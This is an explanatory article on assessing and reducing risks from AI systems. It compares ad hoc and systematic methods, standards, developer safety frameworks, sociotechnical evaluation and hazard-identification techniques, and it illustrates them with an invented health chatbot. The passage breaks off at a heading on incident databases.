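# Assessing and reducing risks from AI systems: ad hoc and systematic methods

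## What makes a risk assessment systematic

Risk assessment for AI means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and whether the people responsible should accept it. Developers do it before they release a model, hospitals and public agencies before they use one, and regulators and outside testers when they check the others' work. The methods come mostly from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have followed written procedures for decades. AI assessors sometimes borrow those procedures and sometimes decide case by case what to ask, how to test and when to stop. It is still unclear which approach finds more of the risk and what resources each requires, and the evidence varies a good deal from method to method.

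In what follows, an AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is that model together with its tools, filters, interface and operators. People nearly always encounter the system rather than the model alone.

### The basic terms

To see how the terms differ, suppose a chatbot gives health advice to the public. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a year, and in 20,000 of them (2%) the user describes a medical emergency.

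A *hazard* is a property, state or condition that can lead to harm. One hazard is the chatbot's tendency to answer some emergencies as if they were minor complaints. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved problems in the field, distinguishes the hazard from the *event*, the particular occurrence through which it takes effect. In this example, the event occurs when the chatbot tells a man with chest pain one night to lie down and rest. The harm is the heart attack that doctors treat three hours late.

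*Risk* is possible harm, described by its *likelihood* and its *severity*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot mishandles one emergency in a hundred, or 200 a year. Some of those 200 people will call an ambulance anyway, so the likelihood of harm is lower than the rate of mishandling. The severity ranges from a wasted hour to death. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the likelihood or the severity. For example, the operator might add a filter that detects phrases such as "can't breathe" and puts the emergency number at the top of the reply. If the filter catches three-quarters of the mishandled cases, 50 a year still get through, and the possible harm from those 50 is the *residual risk*. *Marginal risk* is the risk the chatbot adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as people typing the same symptoms into a search engine.

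AI researchers often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this undermines methods that rely on the distinction. In her example, a language model's output encodes bias for or against certain groups. The bias is the hazard, and an assessor must add a severity and a likelihood to describe the risk. She rates the severity critical, because several people could suffer physical or mental injury, and puts the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. Khlaaf also objects to calling a system safe because it does what its makers intended. A chatbot could give exactly the short, calming replies its designers wanted and still harm a man with chest pain.

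Standards bodies use two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, limits risk to the probability and severity of harm. The chance that the chatbot loses money for its operator is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of work from ISO 31000 and rely on Guide 51 for its content, which seems the right division for systems that can injure people.

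### The five stages

That order of work has five stages. The figures in the right-hand column belong to the invented chatbot.

| Stage | What it produces | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A scope, objectives, and criteria for how much risk is acceptable | Adults writing in English; no more than 20 mishandled emergencies a year |
| Identification | A register of hazards, possible events, existing safeguards and consequences | An entry reading "chest pain answered as indigestion" |
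| Analysis | An estimate of the likelihood and severity of each harm | 200 mishandled emergencies a year, a few of them possibly fatal |
| Evaluation | A decision to accept the risk or reduce it | 200 exceeds the limit of 20, so reduce it |
| Mitigation | Safeguards, and a residual risk to assess afresh | The filter brings 200 down to 50 |

Fifty is still more than 20, so the team acts again to reduce the risk by adding another safeguard, narrowing what the chatbot may discuss, or keeping it off the market. Recording, monitoring and consultation take place throughout all five stages.

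Ziosi and colleagues use "planning" for what ISO 31000 calls establishing the scope, context and criteria. Their "mitigation" is narrower than the standard's "risk treatment", which also covers passing a risk to someone else. For example, an operator that buys insurance against lawsuits treats its own risk without reducing the patient's. In the strict sense, risk assessment consists of identification, analysis and evaluation. Risk management is the whole continuing process that includes these steps, and Khlaaf notes that people often confuse the two.

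### Ad hoc and systematic assessment

A team can go through all five stages and still improvise each one. In an *ad hoc* assessment, the assessors choose the questions, methods and stopping point case by case, and leave no procedure that others could repeat. A *systematic* assessment follows a stated procedure, with a defined scope, an argument that the assessment covers that scope, and a record linking each harm to a safeguard. The difference has little to do with care or talent, and an experienced emergency doctor who tests the chatbot for an afternoon may well find more problems than a junior analyst filling in a form. But a reader who has only the written assessment can check it for five features.

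A systematic risk assessment has a stated scope. Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means a description of the conditions under which a system should behave properly. General-purpose models usually come without one, and she argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible applications. If the chatbot's scope is adults writing in English, nobody should apply the findings to a parent writing in Polish about a baby.

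The procedure should be repeatable, meaning that other people could carry it out without contacting the original team. "Two nurses marked 500 randomly drawn emergency conversations against this list" describes a repeatable procedure, while "Clinicians explored the chatbot's behaviour" is too vague to follow.

An argument for coverage gives a reason to believe that the assessment has missed no large risk, and it is the feature assessors find hardest to supply. A list of harms does not provide that reason, however long it is. The chatbot team would have come closer if it had followed every step from the user's first message to the ambulance's arrival and asked what could go wrong at each one. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that without a systematic way to identify hazards, nobody can be highly certain that they have found every significant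 risk. That seems right, but a team can also follow a systematic method faithfully and still miss something. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which argues for more structure, acknowledges that no current method can give complete safety guarantees.

The record usually takes the form of a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want it to include the risks, the scope and assumptions, the methods of identification and a history of changes. A good register links harms to safeguards, so that an auditor can start from a harm and find the safeguard, and an engineer who wants to remove a filter because it slows replies can look up which harms it guards against.

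Finally, a systematic assessment sets its limits in advance. The chatbot team set its limit at 20 before it tested anything. If it had waited until the filter brought the figure to 50, it would have been somewhat tempted to accept 50.

Few real assessments have all five features or none, so the two terms mark the ends of a scale.

### The case for each

Ad hoc work is fast and cheap, and it lets people pursue unexpected findings. A nurse trying out the invented chatbot might notice that it plays down symptoms whenever a user apologises for bothering it, and spend the rest of the day investigating that. A checklist would be unlikely to include this behaviour. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) see a similar advantage in red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system they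 are testing, which a fixed test does not allow.

The speed of change is also an argument for leaving the form of a risk assessment open. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that a system is safe, without prescribing the form of that argument. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

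That drawback matters when someone else has to rely on the result. Bengio and colleagues report that what a red team finds depends on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because other testers might have found many problems, and without a repeatable procedure there is no good way to know.

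A second team can repeat a systematic assessment, and an auditor can see where it went wrong. It is harder to establish whether systematic assessments also find more problems than unstructured ones. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between the people and machines in a system. With what looks like modest effort, they found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But the pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, not an AI model. The estimate is also a judgement made in hindsight, and no second team did unstructured work on the same service for comparison.

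Other engineers have found that systematic methods take too much work. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who build complex systems, advise those who do or teach the subject. One had designed a hazard analysis method and tried to introduce it at a company. The company liked the thinking it prompted but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Others said that modern software changes so quickly that a meticulous review has to start again as soon as it ends. Teams that kept records mostly used spreadsheets, and one interviewee complained that these made it hard to trace the analysis as the system developed.

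Another reason for informality that emerged from the interviews was that some organisations had discouraged people from looking for hazards, to avoid culpability. This explains part of the resistance to written records, but it doesn't show that unwritten assessment works better. The researchers interviewed only eight of the 37 people they approached through their own contacts and referrals, which is enough to identify some reasons for informality but not to estimate how common they are.

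Systematic methods can also make an assessment look more complete than it is. Ziosi and colleagues cite Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who studied how risk techniques from other industries might transfer to AI and warned that risk taxonomies can have this effect where empirical data are lacking. The procedure can also turn into paperwork. One consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations did hazard analysis mainly to placate newer staff.

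These are serious objections to relying on a procedure alone, but they are weaker reasons for having no procedure, because an improvised assessment can miss just as much and leaves less of a record for anyone to correct. The nurse's discovery is also just as useful if it is entered in the register the next morning. Free exploration is a good way to find hazards, but once a regulator, a hospital or the public has to depend on the conclusion, somebody must be able to check how the assessors reached it.

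### Where the procedures came from

In the late 1940s the US military documented a procedure for checking equipment part by part to identify how each part could fail and what would follow. It developed into today's failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 1975, estimated the probabilities of whole chains of failures that could end in a reactor accident. Reviewers later concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. System safety was by then an established discipline, and from the 2000s Nancy Leveson at MIT and others shifted its focus from broken parts to unsafe interactions among parts, software and people that each behave as the designers expected. International standards for AI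 risk, including ISO/IEC 23894, followed in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these standards deal mainly with narrow systems, which are built for a limited task, and fit poorly with general-purpose models that other firms adapt for their own purposes.

### How leading developers assess risk in 2026

The largest AI developers set out their own methods in safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. In threat modelling, experts work out how a model could contribute to one of these harms. Testers then run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do when it has help to perform at its best, and red teams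 attack the model. If the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability named in the framework, the company is required to apply specified safeguards.

OpenAI's latest releases follow this sequence. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter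 on weapons of mass destruction follows a similar order, from threat modelling to an assessment against Google's critical capability levels and then independent external testing.

Judged by the five features, some parts of this practice are well beyond ad hoc, and others are close to it. It sets limits in advance, but these are limits on what a model can do, used as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. The limits may also not be firm. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. The revision could tighten or loosen the rules, but a limit that a company can change as its model approaches it gives less assurance than a fixed one.

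Records of risk assessments are improving. Anthropic has now committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out its threat models, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The weakest part is still the argument that an assessment covers the relevant hazards. Mylius found that developers' frameworks mentioned using expert workshops and exercises, internal discussions and forecasting to identify hazards, but described no systematic method. Anthropic has since promised to document its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, which is a step towards such a method. Most of these frameworks are deliberately narrow and would not cover the invented chatbot's mishandled emergencies, so whoever runs the chatbot would have to find those failures.

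### Judging how mature a method is

A method can have a procedure and still be a poor one. How far people should trust it depends on whether others can repeat it, whether independent assessors agree when they use it, whether anyone has checked its results against outcomes, and whether there is an accepted standard for it.

An assessment procedure can be repeatable even if its results depend on who applies it. Two pairs of nurses can follow the same instructions to review the same 500 chatbot conversations, yet one pair may count five dangerous replies and the other fifteen. AI risk assessments are often not even repeatable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda by AI scientists from several countries, describes current approaches to measuring AI risk as generally lacking in standardisation, repeatability and precision.

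Assessors can also agree on a number that measures the wrong thing, so agreement is not enough. The same agenda lists three ways tests lack *validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The chatbot may score well because of a quirk in the test, such as every case containing the word "emergency" (weak internal validity). It may do well on tidy test sentences but badly on the fragments that frightened people type (weak external validity). Or the testers may count a reply as safe whenever it includes the ambulance number, even when the rest of the reply advises waiting until morning (weak construct validity).

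Checking estimates against outcomes would expose all three faults. The chatbot's operator could compare its estimate of 50 mishandled emergencies with the number hospitals record over the following year. Developers of general-purpose models can rarely do this, because many of the harms they worry about have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases, which depend largely on voluntary reports, may over-represent cases that attract publicity.

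An accepted standard is the easiest of the four to confirm, but it is the weakest evidence that a method works. IEC 31010, an international catalogue of risk assessment techniques, includes FMEA and many others. An entry there shows that practitioners in some industry use the technique, but it doesn't show that the technique finds the risks of a language model. Even in established industries, a method's use is not a reliable sign that it is useful. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who suggest that professionals carry out hazard analysis mostly because regulation requires it, and question how useful some methods are.

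## Describing the system with the people and institutions around it

Before looking for hazards, a team has to describe what it is assessing, and an AI system includes more than its software. *Sociotechnical analysis* studies a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape its effects. It belongs in the planning stage because a team that leaves someone out at the start will rarely think of harms to them later. Standards already call for much of this analysis. Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations consider suppliers, end users, regulators, affected communities and society at large. IEEE 7010-2020, an engineering standard on human well-being, uses the self-driving car as an example. Ziosi and colleagues note that its list of stakeholders includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates.

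### The health chatbot and its surroundings

In practice the description has to answer five questions. For the invented health chatbot, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| What is the team assessing? | A general-purpose model that one company fine-tuned (trained further) on medical conversations, the operator's instructions to it, a filter for emergency phrases, and a web page |
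| Who uses it? | Adults writing in English, many of them at night, some on behalf of a relative |
| Who else does it affect? | The relatives, ambulance crews, nurses on telephone lines, family doctors |
| Who can change it? | The model's developer, the company that fine-tuned it, the operator, and the hospitals whose phone numbers it gives out |
| Which uses and misuses can the team foresee? | Checking symptoms; also inventing a convincing illness for a sick note, or asking how to get round a prescription |

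Teams often neglect the last question. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The answer should also cover innocent use outside the stated scope, such as parents asking the system about their babies.

Asking who can change the system turns up a hazard that a description of the model would miss. For some emergencies, such as a fever during chemotherapy, the operator's clinicians have approved a reply that tells the user to phone a specialist nurse line at once. Suppose the hospital that runs the line starts closing it at midnight to save money, and nobody tells the operator. Suppose also that 300 people a year receive this reply after midnight. The model has given the approved answer and the filter has worked. A reviewer reading the transcripts would mark all 300 replies as safe,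 so none of them appears among the 200 mishandled emergencies in the team's estimate. The patients meanwhile listen to a recorded message. The remedy is cheap, because someone at the hospital only has to tell the operator when the hours change, but a team that has never thought about the nurse line will not ask for it. (Control diagrams, which a later section explains, are a way of finding such missing messages.)

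### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers according to how much of a system's surroundings they include. In the paper's example of misinformation, testers at the *capability* layer measure whether a system tends to produce false statements. At the *human interaction* layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on wider systems, such as public trust in shared media. These effects depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

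For the chatbot, written test cases would show whether it recognises a heart attack. Trials with users would show whether frightened people understand the reply and act on it. At the systemic layer, an analyst might check whether ambulance calls rise across a region, or whether people put off registering with a doctor because the chatbot seems good enough.

The case for the two outer layers comes from system safety engineering, which is concerned with unsafe interactions. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the practice of assessing each component separately developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings, and it does not fit systems in which people and software interact freely. On their view, capability tests are still necessary as an early indicator, but they cannot establish whether a system is safe. A team can work on all the layers at once, and a finding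 in one often points to a problem in another. For instance, if the chatbot serves people with poor written English badly, that may be an early sign of a wider gap in health between groups.

To see how much of this testing existed, Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They found few or no tests for several kinds of harm, including leaks of private or dangerous information, loss of human autonomy, and damage to jobs or the environment. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three-quarters of all evaluations tested text, while only four tested audio and none tested video. Coverage was uneven even for the harms with the most tests. Of 83 evaluations of how systems portray social groups, 60 covered text alone and about 14 dealt with the association between gender and occupation,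 while age, religion, disability and social class got little attention. The collection will have missed some work because it relied on what one group of researchers knew, but probably not enough to reverse these imbalances.

### The gaps since 2023

Later surveys only partly show whether those gaps have closed. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) extracted 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess whether AI systems respect ethical principles. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between the user and the output (one measure can count under several headings). A quarter is more than "rare" suggests, but 81 of the 201 interaction measures concern trust, and how far people trust a chatbot reveals little about whether it harmed them. Few measures cover interactions across the whole system. Because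 Rismani and colleagues stopped collecting papers in February 2024, their survey mostly confirms the earlier picture from a wider literature and cannot show what has happened since.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. The topics included bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labelers, and scores ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one with enough detail to interpret. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that difference probably arose because the researchers searched for outside studies topic by topic, so those studies were almost certain to address a topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out.

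Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined over time. The environmental decline began after the third quarter of 2023, and some companies that once reported in detail now do so vaguely. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, but they cannot measure a data centre's energy use or a data labeller's pay without the company's figures. Reuel and colleagues examined only properties of the model, not effects on people and society, so even their broad survey does not show how well anyone covers the two outer layers.

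Other work suggests that evaluation at the human interaction layer is still limited. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that safety evaluations of the most advanced models still emphasise fixed benchmarks, third-party annotation and red teaming. They want developers to measure instead how much more harm a person can do with the model than with conventional tools.

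*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), from October, is the newest attempt to fill the gap. It turns 26 existing benchmarks into 809 measures of behaviour, such as whether a model helps a student to reason or just gives the answer. One AI model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the tested system, and another judges the system's behaviour. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. The majority rating of human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

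Whether this counts as evaluation of human interaction is debatable. Weidinger and colleagues held that this layer always requires human participants, and that methods for simulating them were too immature to support decisions. Unlike a test of single answers, ImpactBench can catch behaviour that builds up over several turns. But it measures how a model behaves towards a simulated teenager, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that such behaviours still have to be linked to outcomes in real people.

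### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

One reason to study a system's surroundings is that they can change the risk even when the model stays the same. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, explain this with a scheme from the study of natural disasters that splits risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and buildings within its reach, and vulnerability is how badly the eruption would harm them, given their shelters and evacuation plans. If any of the three is missing, there is no risk. Zanotti and colleagues use the scheme to analyse risk, and keep the usual definition of it.

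The main component of risk differs between AI systems. For a tool that diagnoses skin cancer, it is the hazard, since a single error can kill. A system that recommends videos does little harm at a time but reaches nearly everyone online, so its risk comes mainly from exposure. A social robot in a care home may reach a dozen people and make only social blunders, but its users are frail or easily misled, so its risk comes mainly from their vulnerability.

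To see the effect within one model, suppose the operator runs the hypothetical chatbot on a public website and a hospital also installs it in a waiting room, with no emergency filter in either place.

| | Public website | Hospital waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: share of emergencies it mishandles | 1% | 1% |
| Exposure: emergencies a year | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Vulnerability: share of mishandled cases that nobody else catches | 50% | 5% |
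| People left in danger each year | 100 | 1 |

Multiplying the three is a simplification because the components affect one another. For example, people who are cut off from doctors may also use the website most. Still, a test of the model alone would give the same 1% in both places and would not show the hundredfold difference between them.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found something similar in real answers. They put questions about health and money to three leading models of the time, and had professionals in those areas invent profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile. For highly vulnerable people, ratings of the same answers fell from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". Ratings for people with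 low vulnerability held steady or rose, so the extra information did not simply make the judge stricter.

Users may not be able to solve this just by saying more about themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, the ratings for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, which still left a gap of about a point. Nobody checked the AI judge against human experts, so the exact sizes mean little. But the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects, and a single average score for "the user" seems unlikely to be right for everyone.

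The split also suggests different ways to intervene. An operator can reduce the hazard by restricting what the chatbot will discuss, reduce exposure by opening it to a few thousand people first, and reduce vulnerability by making a nurse available. Zanotti and colleagues favour limited introduction for general-purpose systems, because nobody can list all their uses beforehand and people have little experience with them. But they also recognise that a small, controlled trial is safe partly because it is unlike real life, and that some risks appear only at scale. Testing before release might likewise miss the closed nurse line. Bengio and colleagues warn that such testing is inadequate for problems that may show up only in real use, such as reliance on outdated information.

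### Where to draw the boundary

The description of the chatbot already involves four or five organisations, and that of a real system may involve many more. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, an organisation identifies its own role as a provider, producer or customer of AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models blur these roles, since a customer who fine-tunes a model also becomes a producer. There is no standard way to list what a system depends on, or who is responsible where two parts meet. Proposals exist for an "AI bill of materials", modelled on a manufacturer's parts list. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) offers a classification of suppliers that people without much AI expertise could use to make such an inventory.

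Even with a list of suppliers, the organisation that deploys the system may not know about the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when someone combines several suppliers' technologies.

One way to divide the work is to give each risk to whoever is best placed to deal with it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns developers the risks for which they have substantially more information, access or ability than others in the chain, and applies the same principle to downstream companies. Developers should also tell downstream companies what they need to know. For the invented chatbot, the developer would test whether the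 model states dangerous doses, and the operator would check the nurse line's opening hours. This division is sensible, but it relies on suppliers sharing information that they have commercial reasons to withhold.

Two papers disagree more sharply about whether a company can reuse someone else's risk assessment. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) argues that risks belong to components, so a buyer need not identify them again each time the surrounding parts change. On this view, a model that invents facts still carries that risk even if fine-tuning or filters make it matter less. Since most organisations buy their models from others, the savings could be large. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), by contrast, argues that evaluators already focus on either the underlying model or the finished application, and miss the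 components in between and the ways they interact.

A developer might show that its model's replies always end with a warning to phone for help, while the operator's web page displays only the first sixty words. The developer's assessment is accurate and the page works as designed, but users never see the warning. Reusing the developer's list of risks would save the operator time, but somebody still has to examine each point where one part of the system passes its output to another. The assessment also needs a boundary. It could reasonably include every party whose ordinary decisions could turn a correct reply into a harmful outcome, and record everything beyond that as an assumption.

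Legal categories can speed up scoping, but they are an unreliable substitute for it. Zanotti and colleagues cite the criticism that the European Union's AI Act treats medical devices as high-risk, while a smartwatch that poses similar risks may not be classified that way if it counts as a lifestyle gadget. A company could similarly be tempted to describe a health chatbot as a wellness product to avoid the high-risk category.

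### Whether taking part changes anything

Listing the people a system affects is much easier than giving them a say. Most projects that try to give them a say work with people who have an obvious stake. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) gives the example of child welfare algorithms, where researchers typically consult social workers, parents and officials. It distinguishes these primary stakeholders from secondary ones, who influence AI systems and are influenced by them but have no direct contract with them. The nurses on the telephone line knew about the midnight closure, and they are probably closer to secondary stakeholders.

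The practical argument for participation is that people near the work see hazards that developers cannot. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in which frontline users uncovered such risks, and describes the usual methods of participation, including workshops, role-play and prototypes. Another argument is fairness. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which compares official guidance with company practice, counts 26 organisations that encourage participation as a way to give communities a voice in systems that shape their lives.

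The evidence that participation changes decisions is thinner. *The Right to AI* (2025) assembles nine participatory projects and their outcomes. In a healthcare project, patients, clinicians and ethicists took part in repeated rounds of design, and the reported results were less diagnostic bias and more trust. In another project, the makers ran their algorithm on historical data, and it gave more equitable outcomes than the human-led process it was meant to improve on. These cases show that participation can matter, but not how often it does, since nine examples are not a representative sample and there is seldom a similar project without participation to compare with. *The Right to AI* treats as contested whether such projects shift power over decisions or remain largely symbolic, and notes that people who are consulted late often feel like tokens because the basic design is already fixed.

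*Co-Producing AI* also finds most participatory efforts limited in scope, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues observe that affected communities have few ways to shape what evaluations measure. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that involving stakeholders leads to fairer definitions of the problem, but they list turning stakeholders' input into concrete action on risk as unsolved. So there is a fairly good case that participation affects how teams frame a problem, but only a weak one that it affects whether and how they release a system. If the chatbot team recorded every objection in its risk register, along with what it did in response, an outsider could check for such an effect by counting how many objections had changed anything.

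### The charge of subjectivity

A sceptical engineer might object that all this depends on opinion, since two teams could draw different boundaries around the same chatbot, name different stakeholders and reach different conclusions, with no measurements to support either. Ziosi and colleagues concede part of this, noting that impact assessments leave open which dimensions to examine, such as well-being, fairness or privacy, and that practitioners are unsure how to apply them. Rismani and colleagues found that many of the measures they collected came without guidance on what score should prompt a change.

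Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, take the objection seriously and try to repair the method. They write that assessors usually score likelihood and impact by intuition. Optimism lowers the scores, and the first number anyone mentions tends to anchor the rest. Teams also know that a high score may delay their project. Murphy and Matthews therefore replace the two scores with 64 factors that an assessor can observe or document. To assess the likelihood of a biased outcome, the assessor records whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how often incidents have happened before. The factors for impact include how many people a failure would affect and how hard it would be to fix.

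This lets two assessors who disagree see which answers they differ on. It still requires judgement, because someone had to choose the 64 factors and decide how to combine them. Murphy and Matthews also admit that the likelihood and impact factors overlap somewhat.

Weidinger and colleagues respond instead that narrower tests have the same problem, because every evaluation requires deciding what to measure and what result is good enough. They mention a benchmark for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Its score was a precise number but did not measure harm. They recommend writing down the choices behind a measure and comparing it with other measures of the same harm.

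That reply works well against the claim that sociotechnical analysis is uniquely subjective, but less well against the complaint that its results are hard to act on. How hard they are to act on depends on the layer. The nurse line and the truncated warning are specific faults that particular people can fix. If the analysis concludes that the chatbot may gradually weaken people's ties to their family doctors, it is much less clear who should do what. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that systemic effects are difficult to isolate and that some may stay unknown until after release.

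### Common ground between ethics and safety researchers

The dispute over evidence involves two research communities that mostly ignore each other. AI ethics researchers have traditionally studied discrimination and other harms from systems in use, while AI safety researchers have concentrated on technical failures and dangers from more capable systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields. They used an AI model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

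Among the 163 papers that did engage, the most common theme was doubt about what evaluations can establish, which appeared in about three-quarters of the papers on each side. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and that tests of a model cannot capture its effect on people's perceptions and behaviour. A safety paper on probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, warned that a probe meant to detect truthfulness might be detecting something as simple as the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot show is the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together.

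The finding rests on a small and unusual group of papers, so it is weak evidence of what the other 95% of authors think. An AI model also did the thematic coding, and nobody compared its codes with an independent human reading. The researchers checked the engagement scores by hand, but their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

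AI ethics and AI safety research still use very different methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory work with the people a system affects, an established approach in AI ethics, is almost entirely absent from AI safety research.

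## Finding hazards with lists, incident records and workshops

Once a team has described a system and the people around it, it can ask what might go wrong. In later stages, nobody will estimate or reduce a risk that is missing from the register. Techniques for finding hazards range from an open conversation to a workshop in which a fixed set of words prompts every question. They all draw on what the participants already know, unlike FMEA and STPA, which analyze parts and control loops in more detail.

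### Open brainstorming

In an open brainstorm, a group starts from a blank page and writes down every harm it can think of. This costs little and needs no training. But people forget ideas while waiting to speak, and hold back ones that colleagues might think foolish. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) adds that people who start from a blank page tend to focus on familiar harms, such as privacy breaches, and run out of attention before they reach less obvious ones.

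Which hazards seem familiar depends on who takes part. In *FARSIGHT*, an early study of a tool for anticipating harms, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) watched 42 Google employees list the possible harms of an AI feature. Before getting any help, most began with technical faults, such as a wrong summary, rather than with the people who would use the feature. Engineers discussing the invented health chatbot would probably think of made-up drug doses and leaked medical records long before they thought of a nurse line that closes at midnight.

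### Lists of known risks

A risk list gives the group a starting point. The best-known general list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues compile from existing lists. The first version, in 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents, and by December 2025 the repository contained more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents. It sorts them into seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and socioeconomic harm. It also records whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether the risk arises before or after the system is released. Narrower lists include MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues the tactics that attackers use against AI systems.

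Lists reduce blind spots and give people from different departments a common vocabulary. But their entries are general, so someone still has to turn "false or misleading information" into a specific hazard, such as "chest pain answered as indigestion". Lists can also be long. At two minutes an entry, 1,700 entries would take about 57 hours, so most teams will skip some. Unless they write down a rule for skipping, that choice is as ad hoc as a brainstorm.

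Lists can mislead because they contain only hazards that other people have already noticed. A team that has worked through 200 entries has less time and energy for hazards specific to its own system, and may feel that it has finished. No general list will include the nurse line hazard, because it depends on one hospital's opening hours.

### Incident databases

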